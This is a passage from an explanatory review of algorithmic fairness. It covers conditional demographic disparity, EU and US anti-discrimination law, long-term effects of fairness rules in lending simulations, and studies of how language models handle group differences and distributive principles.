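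The labels matter most when the target is a past decision. If a model learns from managers' hiring decisions, equalized odds requires it to reproduce those decisions, including the prejudiced ones, equally well for men and women. If the target is repayment, equalized odds preserves the gap in repayment between groups, whether or not injustice caused it.

The name "bias-transforming" suggests more than the definition requires. A bank that decides each loan by tossing a coin satisfies demographic parity, which is one of the bias-transforming measures. Wachter and colleagues themselves say that these measures are not automatically appropriate. They claim that using them makes people decide openly which inequalities to accept.

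*Conditional demographic parity* requires equal rates among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary or length of service. To measure departures from it, the three scholars proposed a test called *conditional demographic disparity* in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). It starts by comparing a group's share of the refusals with its share of the favourable decisions:

disparity = (share of refusals) − (share of favourable decisions)

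One then calculates this difference for each set of similar people and averages the results, giving larger sets more weight. Suppose a company awards bonuses to its staff.

| | Men | Women | Men with a bonus | Women with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 80 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Part-time | 20 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| All staff | 100 | 100 | 65 | 45 |

Women make up 61 percent of the staff without a bonus and 41 percent of those with one, a disparity of 20 points. Among full-time staff, women make up a third of both groups, and among part-time staff, three-quarters of both. The conditional disparity is therefore zero, and working hours account for the whole gap.

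The test does not show whether working hours justify the gap. If the company offers mothers only part-time work, a result of zero would hide the problem. Equalized odds has the same structure, since it compares people who have the same target value, but someone who uses the conditional test has to name the condition and defend it.

American and European courts might treat this company differently. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) report in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* that the EU's Court of Justice examines whether rules that disadvantage part-time workers indirectly discriminate by sex, because more women than men work part-time. American courts have refused to apply the equivalent doctrine to part-time work.

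### European law

EU law forbids *direct discrimination*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. It also forbids *indirect discrimination*, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A minimum height for a job, for example, excludes more women than men. Once a claimant has made an initial case, the organisation must show that it did not discriminate or that its rule is justified. To be justified, the rule must pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. A fire service can probably justify a strength test, for example.

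Wachter and colleagues argue from the court's case law that these rules aim at substantive equality. They find that some tests the courts use for indirect discrimination resemble demographic parity, although courts do not expect exact equality. They conclude that a company using a bias-preserving measure in a field with known and unjustified inequality may give claimants evidence for an initial case. The company would then have to justify the gap, and equal error rates alone would not do so. Their conclusion is a legal argument, not a ruling about an algorithm. The legal scholar Marc De Vos, whom they cite, criticises legislators and the court for never clearly defining the substantive equality they want.

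EU law permits *positive action* (measures that favour a disadvantaged group) within limits. The Court of Justice set the main limits in cases about women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that gave automatic priority to women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let an individual man's circumstances override that priority. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex.

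By analogy, a hiring model that automatically adds ten points to every woman's score would be hard to defend if the scores were accurate. A model that flags close calls for a human reviewer, who may consider under-representation, looks much safer. Correcting a test that underestimates women is different, because it makes the comparison of qualifications more accurate.

Developers also need data to find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic or religious group, and European data protection law generally restricts the use of such data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. They may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if:

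- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- they limit reuse, protect the data and control who has access
- they do not pass the data to anyone else
- they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends
- they record why they needed the data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, so who may rely on it depends on the version in force. Both versions concern the use of data to find and fix bias, so a bank that may test a model with data on ethnicity is not thereby allowed to set a different cut-off for each ethnic group.

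Some governments impose a broader duty. The Fairer Scotland Duty, which Boehmer and Kreisel mention, requires certain public bodies to consider how their decisions could reduce inequalities of outcome. This duty to consider inequality does not prescribe a remedy, so a public body could change a service without changing its model.

### American law

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. Green associates the ban on disparate treatment with formal equality and the rules on disparate impact, at least partly, with substantive equality. Hellman explains that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not forbid disparate impact by race or sex, but some statutes do, including Title VII of the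 Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment.

Since 1978, federal guidelines have used a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact in hiring. If a company hires 50 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.4. A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, suggests disparate impact. But Kirat and colleagues point out that the worker must also identify the practice responsible and provide strong statistical evidence. The employer can reply that the practice is a business necessity, and the worker may then have to show that the employer refused a less harmful alternative.

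The combination can place conflicting demands on a developer. Cofone observes in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that avoiding disparate treatment means leaving protected characteristics out, while avoiding disparate impact means taking them into account. Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly banned adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates did well. The court held that before an employer takes such a step because of race, it needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

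Green therefore thinks that antidiscrimination law would generally bar proposals such as algorithmic reparation. Cofone suggests altering the training data instead. A model trained on reweighted data can score new applicants without data on their race, so it applies one formula and one cut-off to everyone. A court might still object that the developer chose the weights by race. The law also gives developers an incentive to use reweighting rather than separate cut-offs, even though reweighting makes the size of a correction much harder to see.

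In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court further limited correction for past injustice by ruling that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. The majority objected that the programmes had no measurable goals or end point, relied on racial stereotypes and disadvantaged some applicants because of their race. Using a model that adds points for race alone is the kind of policy the court rejected. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected his or her life, as long as they judge the applicant as an individual. A college could therefore respond to an injustice a student describes, which fits Hellman's theory better than Eidelson's.

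In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, on the stated grounds that it pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The order tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and asks the attorney general to begin repealing some of them. In September 2025, the federal agency that handles employment discrimination moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal funding.

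An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring such claims under Title VII and the federal law against age discrimination. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than 100 jobs, represent other older applicants in an age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens job candidates. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

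Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that also cover automated decisions. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, whatever the employer intended. The federal government may challenge such laws. In another executive order in December 2025, the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI regulation. An employer that hires nationwide could therefore face a state claim if it leaves a disparity in place, and a federal disparate-treatment claim if it uses race to remove it.

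## How today's decisions change later opportunities

A selection rate only measures who is approved at the time of the decision, so a bank can close the gap in approval rates between two groups without learning whether the people it approved are better off a year later. Those later outcomes matter for life chances because people who gain one opportunity have an advantage in competing for the next. Separate cut-offs led to 200 more loans for Group B, and 60 of the new borrowers defaulted. Whether that policy improved the group's prospects depends on how much a default harms borrowers and how much a repaid loan helps them.

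### How a loan changes a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of this. People with credit score x repay a loan with probability ρ(x). Repayment changes their score by c₊ points, and default changes it by c₋, a negative number. The expected change for a borrower is

Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

In the experiments in "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning," repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. A loan therefore raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A borrower with a 90 percent chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, and one with a 50 percent chance loses 37.5.

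For a whole group, the expected change in the average score is

Δμ = sum over all scores x of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan. Liu and colleagues call a positive result improvement, zero stagnation and a negative result decline.

Suppose a bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so that it breaks even at an 80 percent chance of repayment. It serves a large group of 900 people, of whom 720 have a 95 percent chance of repaying and 180 have a 50 percent chance. It also serves a small, poorer group of 100:

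| Chance of repaying | People in small group | Expected change in score | Bank's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 60 | −37.5 | −1.5 |

The bank chooses the most profitable policy that its fairness rule allows, except in the last row, where it aims to raise the small group's average score.

| Policy | Loans to small group | Change in small group's average score | Bank's profit |
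|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20 | +10.5 | 550 |
| Equal approval rates | 80 | −3.0 | 480 |
| Equal true positive rates | about 86 | −5.1 | 472 |
| Best for the small group | 40 | +12.0 | 540 |

When it must approve both groups at the same rate, the bank approves 80 percent of each, because turning away reliable borrowers in the large group would cost it more than the extra defaults in the small one. Forty of the new loans go to people who are as likely to default as to repay, and the small group's average score falls, so the rule harms the group it was supposed to help. Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population, because the bank then sets the common rate mainly to suit the larger group.

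Liu and colleagues show that equal approval rates and equal true positive rates can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that either rule can be the better of the two. They suggest directly maximising the disadvantaged group's expected gain while limiting the bank's loss of profit. In the example, this costs the bank less than 2 percent of its profit.

They also applied the model to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal true positive rates had about the same effect as maximising profit, and neither lowered the average. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the policies lowered it. A bank facing such losses lends only to people with at least a 91 percent chance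 of repaying, so it refuses many who would gain from a loan. A rule that makes it lend more can help them. Fairness rules also do better when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay.

The scores and default rates in this experiment are real, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the researchers did not follow any borrower after a loan. The model also uses only averages. Under the policy best for the small group, 8 of the 40 borrowers still default and lose 150 points each.

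### Lending over many rounds

A bank lends repeatedly, and each round changes who applies in the next. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes Google software for simulating this and reports that equal true positive rates in every round need not produce equal rates overall. Suppose a lender approves half of each group's creditworthy applicants in a bad year and 90 percent in a good year. Group A has 100 creditworthy applicants in the bad year and 300 in the good year, while Group B has 300 in the bad year and 100 in the good year. Over the two years, the lender approves 80 percent of Group A's creditworthy applicants and only 60 percent of Group B's.

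Chance can also create disparities between groups. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups that start out the same and always receive fair decisions. Random differences still produce a temporary gap between them, and network effects can turn a small advantage into a lasting disparity. A developer who achieves parity once therefore has to keep checking for it.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, are more optimistic. They classify applicants by whether the lender expects a profit and whether the applicant's score should rise. With the numbers in the example above, the types are:

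| | Score expected to rise | Score expected to fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender expects a profit** | Above 80%: "profitable and improving" | Nobody: "extractive candidates" |
| **Lender expects a loss** | 67% to 80%: "investment candidates" | Below 67%: "unprofitable and degrading" |

There are no extractive candidates here because the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than borrowers need to keep their scores from falling on average. A lender that lost only 1 unit on a default would break even at a 50 percent chance of repayment. It could profit from lending to someone with a 60 percent chance, whose score would fall by 15 points on average.

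Jabbari and Wang call a policy fair if it leaves only a small gap between the groups' average scores. In a single round, meeting this standard can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even when the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the cost can be small, because a lender that invests in people whose scores should rise loses money on some of them at first but later has more reliable borrowers. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, the policy that maximised expected growth in scores narrowed the gap and earned more than the three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) also concludes that short-term and long-term fairness need not conflict.

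This result depends partly on the fact that credit scores, unlike wealth, have a maximum, so the richer group eventually runs out of room to improve and the poorer group catches up. The investment policy also never lends to people whose scores would be likely to fall, so any gap caused by one group having more such people remains.

Many of these studies assume that the lender eventually learns whether each applicant would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that a real lender learns this only about the people it approves. If it calculates true positive rates from those people alone, it will get 100 percent for every group, because it approved everyone it knows to have repaid. The paper's method therefore uses a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. It trains the lending policy by *reinforcement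 learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. It also encourages the policy to approve enough uncertain applicants to keep the second model's predictions reliable.

In simulated lending, ordinary reinforcement learning left a gap of 38 percentage points between the groups' true positive rates. Three existing methods with fairness constraints left gaps of 30 to 41 points. The new method reduced the gap to 3 points, but also reduced the lender's reward by 23 percent. The new method did less well in a simulation of a course that prepares students for Brazil's national school exam. No method met the target of a gap in pass rates of no more than 5 points. The gap averaged 12 points with the new method and 15 with ordinary training. Valdrighi and colleagues explain that students' starting positions strongly influenced their results, so the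 selection policy had less effect.

*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) compares several fairness objectives in another lending simulator. Objectives based on equal true positive rates left a fifth to a quarter of each group without any loan, and the disadvantaged group's access to credit kept declining. Only an objective that measured people's outcomes, instead of the lender's decisions, kept results fair between groups, within them and over time. Equal true positive rates had looked harmless in Liu and colleagues' credit data, which covered one round of lending.

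### When people respond to the system

People may change their behaviour because of how a system treats them. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a 2020 study in which a favourable decision can either give people a "leg-up" that helps them become qualified or cause a "lack of motivation" to stay qualified. Fairness constraints helped only when the first effect was stronger. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals.

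Such responses also affect the impossibility result, which applies when groups have different base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, ask what happens if an institution can change the base rates. In their model, each person chooses whether to comply with a rule, such as reporting income honestly. Complying costs the person c, and a favourable decision, such as escaping an audit, is worth r. People who comply receive that decision at the true positive rate, and people who do not comply receive it at the false positive rate. A person therefore complies if

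c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are low enough. The institution first gives both groups the same error rates, which satisfies equalized odds. It then adjusts r, the *stakes*, until both groups comply equally often, which satisfies predictive parity as well. Penn and Patty give three examples in which costs follow a bell curve:

| Average cost in X and Y | Standard deviation in X and Y | Compliance without incentives | Stakes | Compliance with incentives |
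|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% and 16% | Higher for Y | 50% in both |
| 0 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 50% and 16% | Equal | 84% in both |
| 0 and −1 | 2 and 1 | 50% and 84% | Equal, but favouring those who break the rule | 16% in both |

In the first example, costs are higher throughout Group Y, so equal stakes cannot produce equal compliance. To achieve it, the institution has to attach different consequences to the same decision for each group. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income and benefits that depend on income. In the second example, strong incentives raise both groups to the same level of compliance. In the third, equal stakes produce equal compliance only if the institution discourages people from obeying the rule, which is a form of levelling down.

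The theorem is consistent with the earlier impossibility results because it drops their assumption that base rates are fixed. It covers only behaviour that people can still change, so it might apply to future tax returns but not to past crimes or medical diagnoses.

Two groups can also comply at the same rate but bear unequal burdens. In the second example, the average burden among people who comply is 0.71 in Group Y and −0.58 in Group X. The negative value means that people in Group X who comply would, on balance, want to do so anyway. A larger reward persuades more people in Group Y to comply but does not reduce the burden of complying.

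### Adding support to the decision

A college could instead lighten the burden with tutoring or a scholarship. Arif Khan and colleagues add this support to the college place under Rawls's principle, because they read the principle as requiring that equally talented people also have equal prospects in the *next* contest. They recommend this approach for decisions that give people a critical chance to develop, and accept that it may mean giving up some benefit today for more equality later.

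A system that can only accept or refuse people cannot give equally talented people the same chance of success after the decision. Suppose 90 percent of talented students from rich families would graduate from a college if admitted, compared with 60 percent of equally talented students from poor families. Admitting both groups at the same rate leaves a gap of 30 percentage points in their graduation rates. To close it, the college needs at least a third option, admission with support.

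In lending, too, support can change whether a loan is likely to help the borrower. Suppose financial advice and a flexible repayment schedule would raise a borrower's chance of repaying from 50 to 75 percent. The expected change in the borrower's score would go from −37.5 to +18.75 points, so someone who is always refused under the investment policy would become a candidate for investment. The bank would still expect to lose 0.25 units on the loan, plus the cost of the support, so it would need a subsidy or a reason to accept the loss.

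Offering support also changes what the model has to predict. A college that offers tutoring to the applicants with the highest predicted grades may spend its money on the students who need tutoring least. The college needs to know how much tutoring would improve each student's chances, and it cannot learn this from records of students who never had a tutor. Valdrighi and colleagues leave choices with more than two options to future work.

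### Scarce data and assumed dynamics

The long-term results above come from mathematical models and simulations, not from following real borrowers or students for years. Such data are hard to collect, and training a reinforcement learning system on real decisions would expose people to its mistakes. Economic changes are a further difficulty. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that economic trends can change who applies for loans, and Liu and colleagues studied a single round partly because economic conditions may matter more than lending decisions over longer periods.

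A partial lottery, like those proposed for scarce places, could provide some of the missing evidence. If a bank drew lots among applicants near its cut-off and followed both winners and losers, it could measure the effect of a loan on people in that group. It would still know little about people far below the cut-off.

Without such evidence, the conclusions depend heavily on the assumed dynamics. Suppose a default in the earlier example removed 75 points instead of 150. Equal approval rates would then raise the small group's average by 18 points and maximising profit would raise it by 12, so the ranking of the two policies would reverse. Liu and colleagues also assume that a refusal does not affect a person's score, an assumption that would be wrong if refused applicants turned to more expensive lenders and then defaulted.

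Developers can find out which assumptions matter by using *FairSense* (2025), which simulates a system and its surroundings under many settings to see which most affect long-term fairness. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers a training method that keeps the probability of producing a model with an unfair long-term impact below a limit the user chooses. But this guarantee still requires a measure of long-term impact, and a credit score, for example, may be a poor measure of how someone's life is going.

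### Who answers for what happens later

A bank can reasonably deny responsibility if a borrower loses a job for unrelated reasons two years after getting a loan, because the bank decides only who gets a loan, not what borrowers do afterwards. This argument is much weaker when the harm comes from a default that the bank itself considered likely, since its model exists to predict defaults.

Institutions also choose many of the consequences of their decisions. Penn and Patty point out that they routinely set fines, sentence lengths and benefit levels. A court that imposes a longer sentence because of a risk score bears some responsibility for the effects of that sentence. A college has less control over whether its students graduate, but it decides how much tutoring to fund.

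Jabbari and Wang give banks a self-interested reason to lend to investment candidates. They describe the early losses as a down payment, which the lender recovers as borrowers become more reliable. The lender recovers its losses only if it can afford to wait and the borrowers stay. If they use their better scores to get cheaper loans elsewhere, competitors profit from lending that the first bank made at a loss. A private bank may therefore refuse to invest even when lending would benefit borrowers and the banking sector as a whole, which strengthens the case for a public subsidy or a rule that applies to every lender.

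## Applying fairness principles to language models

A bank's credit model makes one kind of prediction about one kind of applicant. Many organisations now use *language models* instead. Developers train these systems on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then train them further to follow instructions. A company might use a model to rank job applicants while a tenant uses the same model to write to a landlord.

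### No single target, population or decision

Statistical measures of fairness require an outcome, a decision and a set of people to compare. If someone asks a language model for help with a cover letter, there is no recorded outcome to predict and nobody to accept or refuse, so the developer cannot calculate a true positive rate. An employer that uses the model to shortlist applicants could calculate that rate, but the result would apply only to that employer's applicants.

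*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main technical definitions of fairness and argues that none can make a general-purpose model fair. A developer cannot simply leave out sensitive attributes, because ordinary text is full of them. If a story says that Alice found Brazil easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting her nationality removes the explanation. Models can also infer people's age, sex and location from how they write.

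Whether a model's error rates are equal depends on the population, so a model that achieves equal rates in one town may not in another. Fairness requirements also differ between uses. A lender should usually ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, so removing this information from the model would help with lending and harm medical care. Counterfactual fairness would require a causal graph for every use. Combining two fair systems, such as one that writes text and one that draws pictures, does not guarantee a fair result.

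Some definitions of fairness no longer serve their purpose when applied to language models. A search engine can be fair to websites by giving them equal exposure. A language model that explains how to roast coffee without sending the reader to any website also meets this definition, because every website gets zero exposure.

"Impossibility" is a weaker claim here than in the COMPAS dispute, because Anthis and colleagues did not develop their argument mathematically and accept that a new definition might avoid the problems. They make a good case that nobody can certify a model as fair for every use, but a model might still be fair enough for a particular use. They recommend testing particular uses with help from the people affected, and want developers to share data on how people use their models. They also suggest using AI to help with testing, since people cannot test every use by hand.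 Models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in whatever way the situation requires, though a model that enforces fairness could also reinforce its own blind spots.

### Knowing when a group difference matters

To follow such an instruction, a model would have to recognise when group membership is relevant. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call this ability *difference awareness* in their paper *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model ignores group differences.

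They then wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four benchmarks test facts, including American law. The other four depend on value judgements, which the researchers state. Here are some examples:

| Topic | Groups differ | Groups do not differ |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum (fact) | Protestants have a better claim than Catholics to asylum from Mexico | Neither Christians nor Buddhists have a good claim to asylum from Cambodia |
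| Jobs (value) | Employers should try to recruit more Black management analysts | No special effort is needed for travel ticket agents |
| Culture (value) | A white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest | Anyone may wear a tiara |

A model gets two scores:

DiffAware = correct distinctions / questions where the groups differ

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

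Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions where they differ, and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of the other 1,000. Its DiffAware is 60 percent. Its CtxtAware is 75 percent, because it was right in 600 of the 800 questions where it distinguished the groups. A model that always favours the disadvantaged group could get 100 percent on DiffAware but only 50 percent on CtxtAware. Guessing gives about 33 percent on both.

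Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. GPT-4o and the smaller Gemma model scored at least 95 percent on older fairness tests but rarely above 75 percent on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. Models with better general knowledge scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

The researchers also added standard "debiasing" prompts to three of the larger models, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". These prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was overrepresented. When the researchers prompted for equity instead, DiffAware rose on the value questions, but the models also began to distinguish between groups where they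 should not. The prompts changed how readily the models distinguished between groups, but did not make them more accurate about when to do so.

The value benchmarks also depend on assumed answers to disputed questions. The one about jobs assumes that affirmative action is needed to correct past discrimination, so a low score may reflect a different political view. Wang and colleagues accept this and invite users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share. In the job questions, the job is also always well paid when the right answer favours one group and poorly paid when it favours neither, so a model could do well by using only the pay.

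### How newer models do

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, ran the same benchmarks on newer models. They presented the questions in 22 formats, for example with lettered or numbered options. These are the lowest and highest average scores across the formats:

| Value benchmark | GPT-5.5 DiffAware | GPT-5.5 CtxtAware | Claude Sonnet 4.6 DiffAware | Claude Sonnet 4.6 CtxtAware |
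|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 14–40% | 96–99% | 51–64% | 89–99% |
| Offensive phrases | 26–55% | 86–93% | 34–58% | 91–98% |
| Jobs | 70–88% | 74–86% | 76–97% | 62–72% |
| Culture | 47–61% | 95–99% | 68–85% | 78–95% |

On most of these benchmarks, the models seldom distinguished between groups without good reason, but they often failed to do so when they should have. On questions about jobs, they usually supported efforts to recruit an underrepresented group, but they also supported such efforts when they were unnecessary by the benchmark's standard.

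Tang and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind are unreliable, because the format explained at least 90 percent of the variation in DiffAware for half of the combinations of model and benchmark. That figure compares the effect of format with random variation between repeated runs of the same model, so it does not show that format matters more than the choice of model. On harmful assumptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in its worst format than GPT-5.5 did in its best. On offensive phrases, the two models' ranges overlap so much that either could score higher in a single test.

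### Stating a principle in words

A developer can also write a principle in ordinary language and have the model apply it, either by including it in the instructions that accompany each request or by using it in training. In *constitutional AI*, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and compares answers using a list of written principles, and training then favours the answers that better fit the principles.

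A written principle can cover requests that nobody foresaw because it needs no target variable or fixed population, but someone still has to interpret it. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) gives models works by Mill, Rawls, Nozick and others to follow when allocating resources. Its utilitarian version gives resources to whoever would benefit most, measuring benefit as the chance of survival weighted by how far treatment meets clinical need. Mill did not choose that measure, so the researchers had to decide what to distribute, just as the designers of a numerical model do.

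Developers' own statements about fairness can be quite thin. One of Wang and colleagues' debiasing prompts, adapted from an early constitutional AI principle, requests the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible", which is close to formal fairness. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that "Public clarity about model behavior matters for both fairness and safety." Publishing the rules lets people check whether a model follows them, but the rules themselves could be formal or substantive. Neither statement includes an instruction to consider how people came to be unequal.

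### Choosing a principle behind the veil of ignorance

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested which principle people would choose for an AI assistant if they did not know how that principle would affect them. They recruited 2,508 people online for five experiments and analysed the answers of 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

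Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, in which some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones. The other three players were bots, although most participants believed they were human. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players with dense fields, or it could help the players who were worst off. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards.

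According to a chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), almost three-quarters of participants who chose behind the veil of ignorance told the assistant to help the worst-off. In the first experiment, the odds of choosing this principle were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it, and in the next three they were 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. The fifth experiment called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their effects only in charts, and the veil made no significant difference. In their summary, Gabriel and McKee nevertheless describe the pattern as consistent across all five experiments.

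The researchers then asked participants what they would choose if they played again from a different field. In the second experiment, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have gained by changing their choice. In this group, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil made the same choice again, compared with 30 percent of those who had not.

Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works by making people consider fairness. In the first experiment, whether people mentioned fairness explained about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk explained 6.5 percent. But people gave their reasons after choosing, and those who had just chosen to help the worst-off were likely to explain their choice as fair. The veil also had an effect in the fourth experiment, where participants knew the other players were bots and so had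 nobody to be fair to. Together with the result for "Principle A" and "Principle B", this suggests that the wording caused part of the effect.

Participants also had only two options. Many might have preferred a compromise, supported in earlier experiments, that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and Gabriel call the work a proof of concept with a relatively small British sample, and add that choosing principles for real systems requires democratic legitimacy.

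### Which principles models apply by default

The assistant in the harvesting game followed its principle because the researchers had programmed it to. A language model may already favour some other principle, and several studies have tested for such a preference by asking models to share out goods.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) compared models' allocations with several standards, including Rawls's priority for the worst-off. The allocations matched human preferences poorly, and models failed to use money to even out unequal shares. Some models gave very different allocations when they could choose from a list than when they had to devise their own.

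In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had models play one of four pirates dividing ten items, and compared their answers with those of 150 people. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the pirate and the pirate's share is worth $73. The share is *proportional* because it is worth more than a quarter of the treasure, $59. The division is *envy-free* if no pirate would prefer anyone else's share. Models were much more likely than people to accept envy-free divisions as fair, and they judged weaker standards more harshly. Unlike people, they almost never agreed to a swap that would help another pirate but reduce the value of their own share.

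The fairness standard the models applied also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether a share was acceptable, the models' written reasoning usually compared it with a proportional or envy-free share. When they asked whether the pirate wanted to swap, the reasoning was mostly about the pirate's own gain. A company that wants a model to divide goods fairly could therefore change the principle the model applies by rewording its request.

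The pirates all have equal claims, so this experiment cannot show how models treat need or past disadvantage. Medical examples come closer to showing this. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that all 11 models tested put justice ahead of the other principles of medical ethics, but most often took justice to mean equal shares, and less often priority for need or equity. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models held patients responsible for behaviour that had made them ill, yet overwhelmingly preferred to allocate treatment at random and rated allocation by past behaviour as unfair. Luck egalitarians might expect responsibility to count, but those who think even a negligent driver should get medical care could agree with the models.

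*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes an early test in which a model acted as a recruiter of freelancers. The model favored freelancers who closely matched the project, had relevant experience and had a good reputation on the platform. This is formal fairness, and it has the usual *before* problem, because freelancers build experience and reputation by winning earlier jobs.

### Whether a stated principle changes decisions

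Wang and colleagues' prompts changed many answers, so written instructions affect more than a model's explanations. It is harder to get a model to apply a principle only where it fits.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of applying fairness principles to ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. The first put Rawls's principles of liberty and difference into the prompt. The second also had the model decide whether the case called for equal or different treatment before answering the question. The second method produced higher DiffAware scores than the principles alone in nearly every comparison. The researchers conclude that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler.

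Their use of Rawls is loose, since his liberty principle protects freedoms such as the vote and does not require treating groups alike in every decision. The first step was also inaccurate. Different treatment was the right label for half of the questions in each benchmark, but GPT-5.6-Luna chose it for 97 percent of the questions about jobs and 11 percent of those about culture. One of the Llama models chose it for at least 98 percent of the questions in every benchmark. A model that nearly always chooses different treatment will easily score well on DiffAware, so some of the improvement may have come from defaulting to that label instead of from better judgement.

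The researchers then replaced the models' own labels with correct ones in one test and wrong ones in another. Correct labels improved the answers about jobs and culture. On questions about harmful assumptions and offensive phrases, the label made little difference, and one model sometimes did as well or better with wrong labels. The principle a model had just selected did not reliably determine its decision on those questions.

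*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a similar gap for values in general. The values that models endorsed in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values their choices expressed in realistic scenarios. The correlation for people was 0.41, so people show this gap too, but developers still should not treat a model's description of its values as evidence of how it will act.

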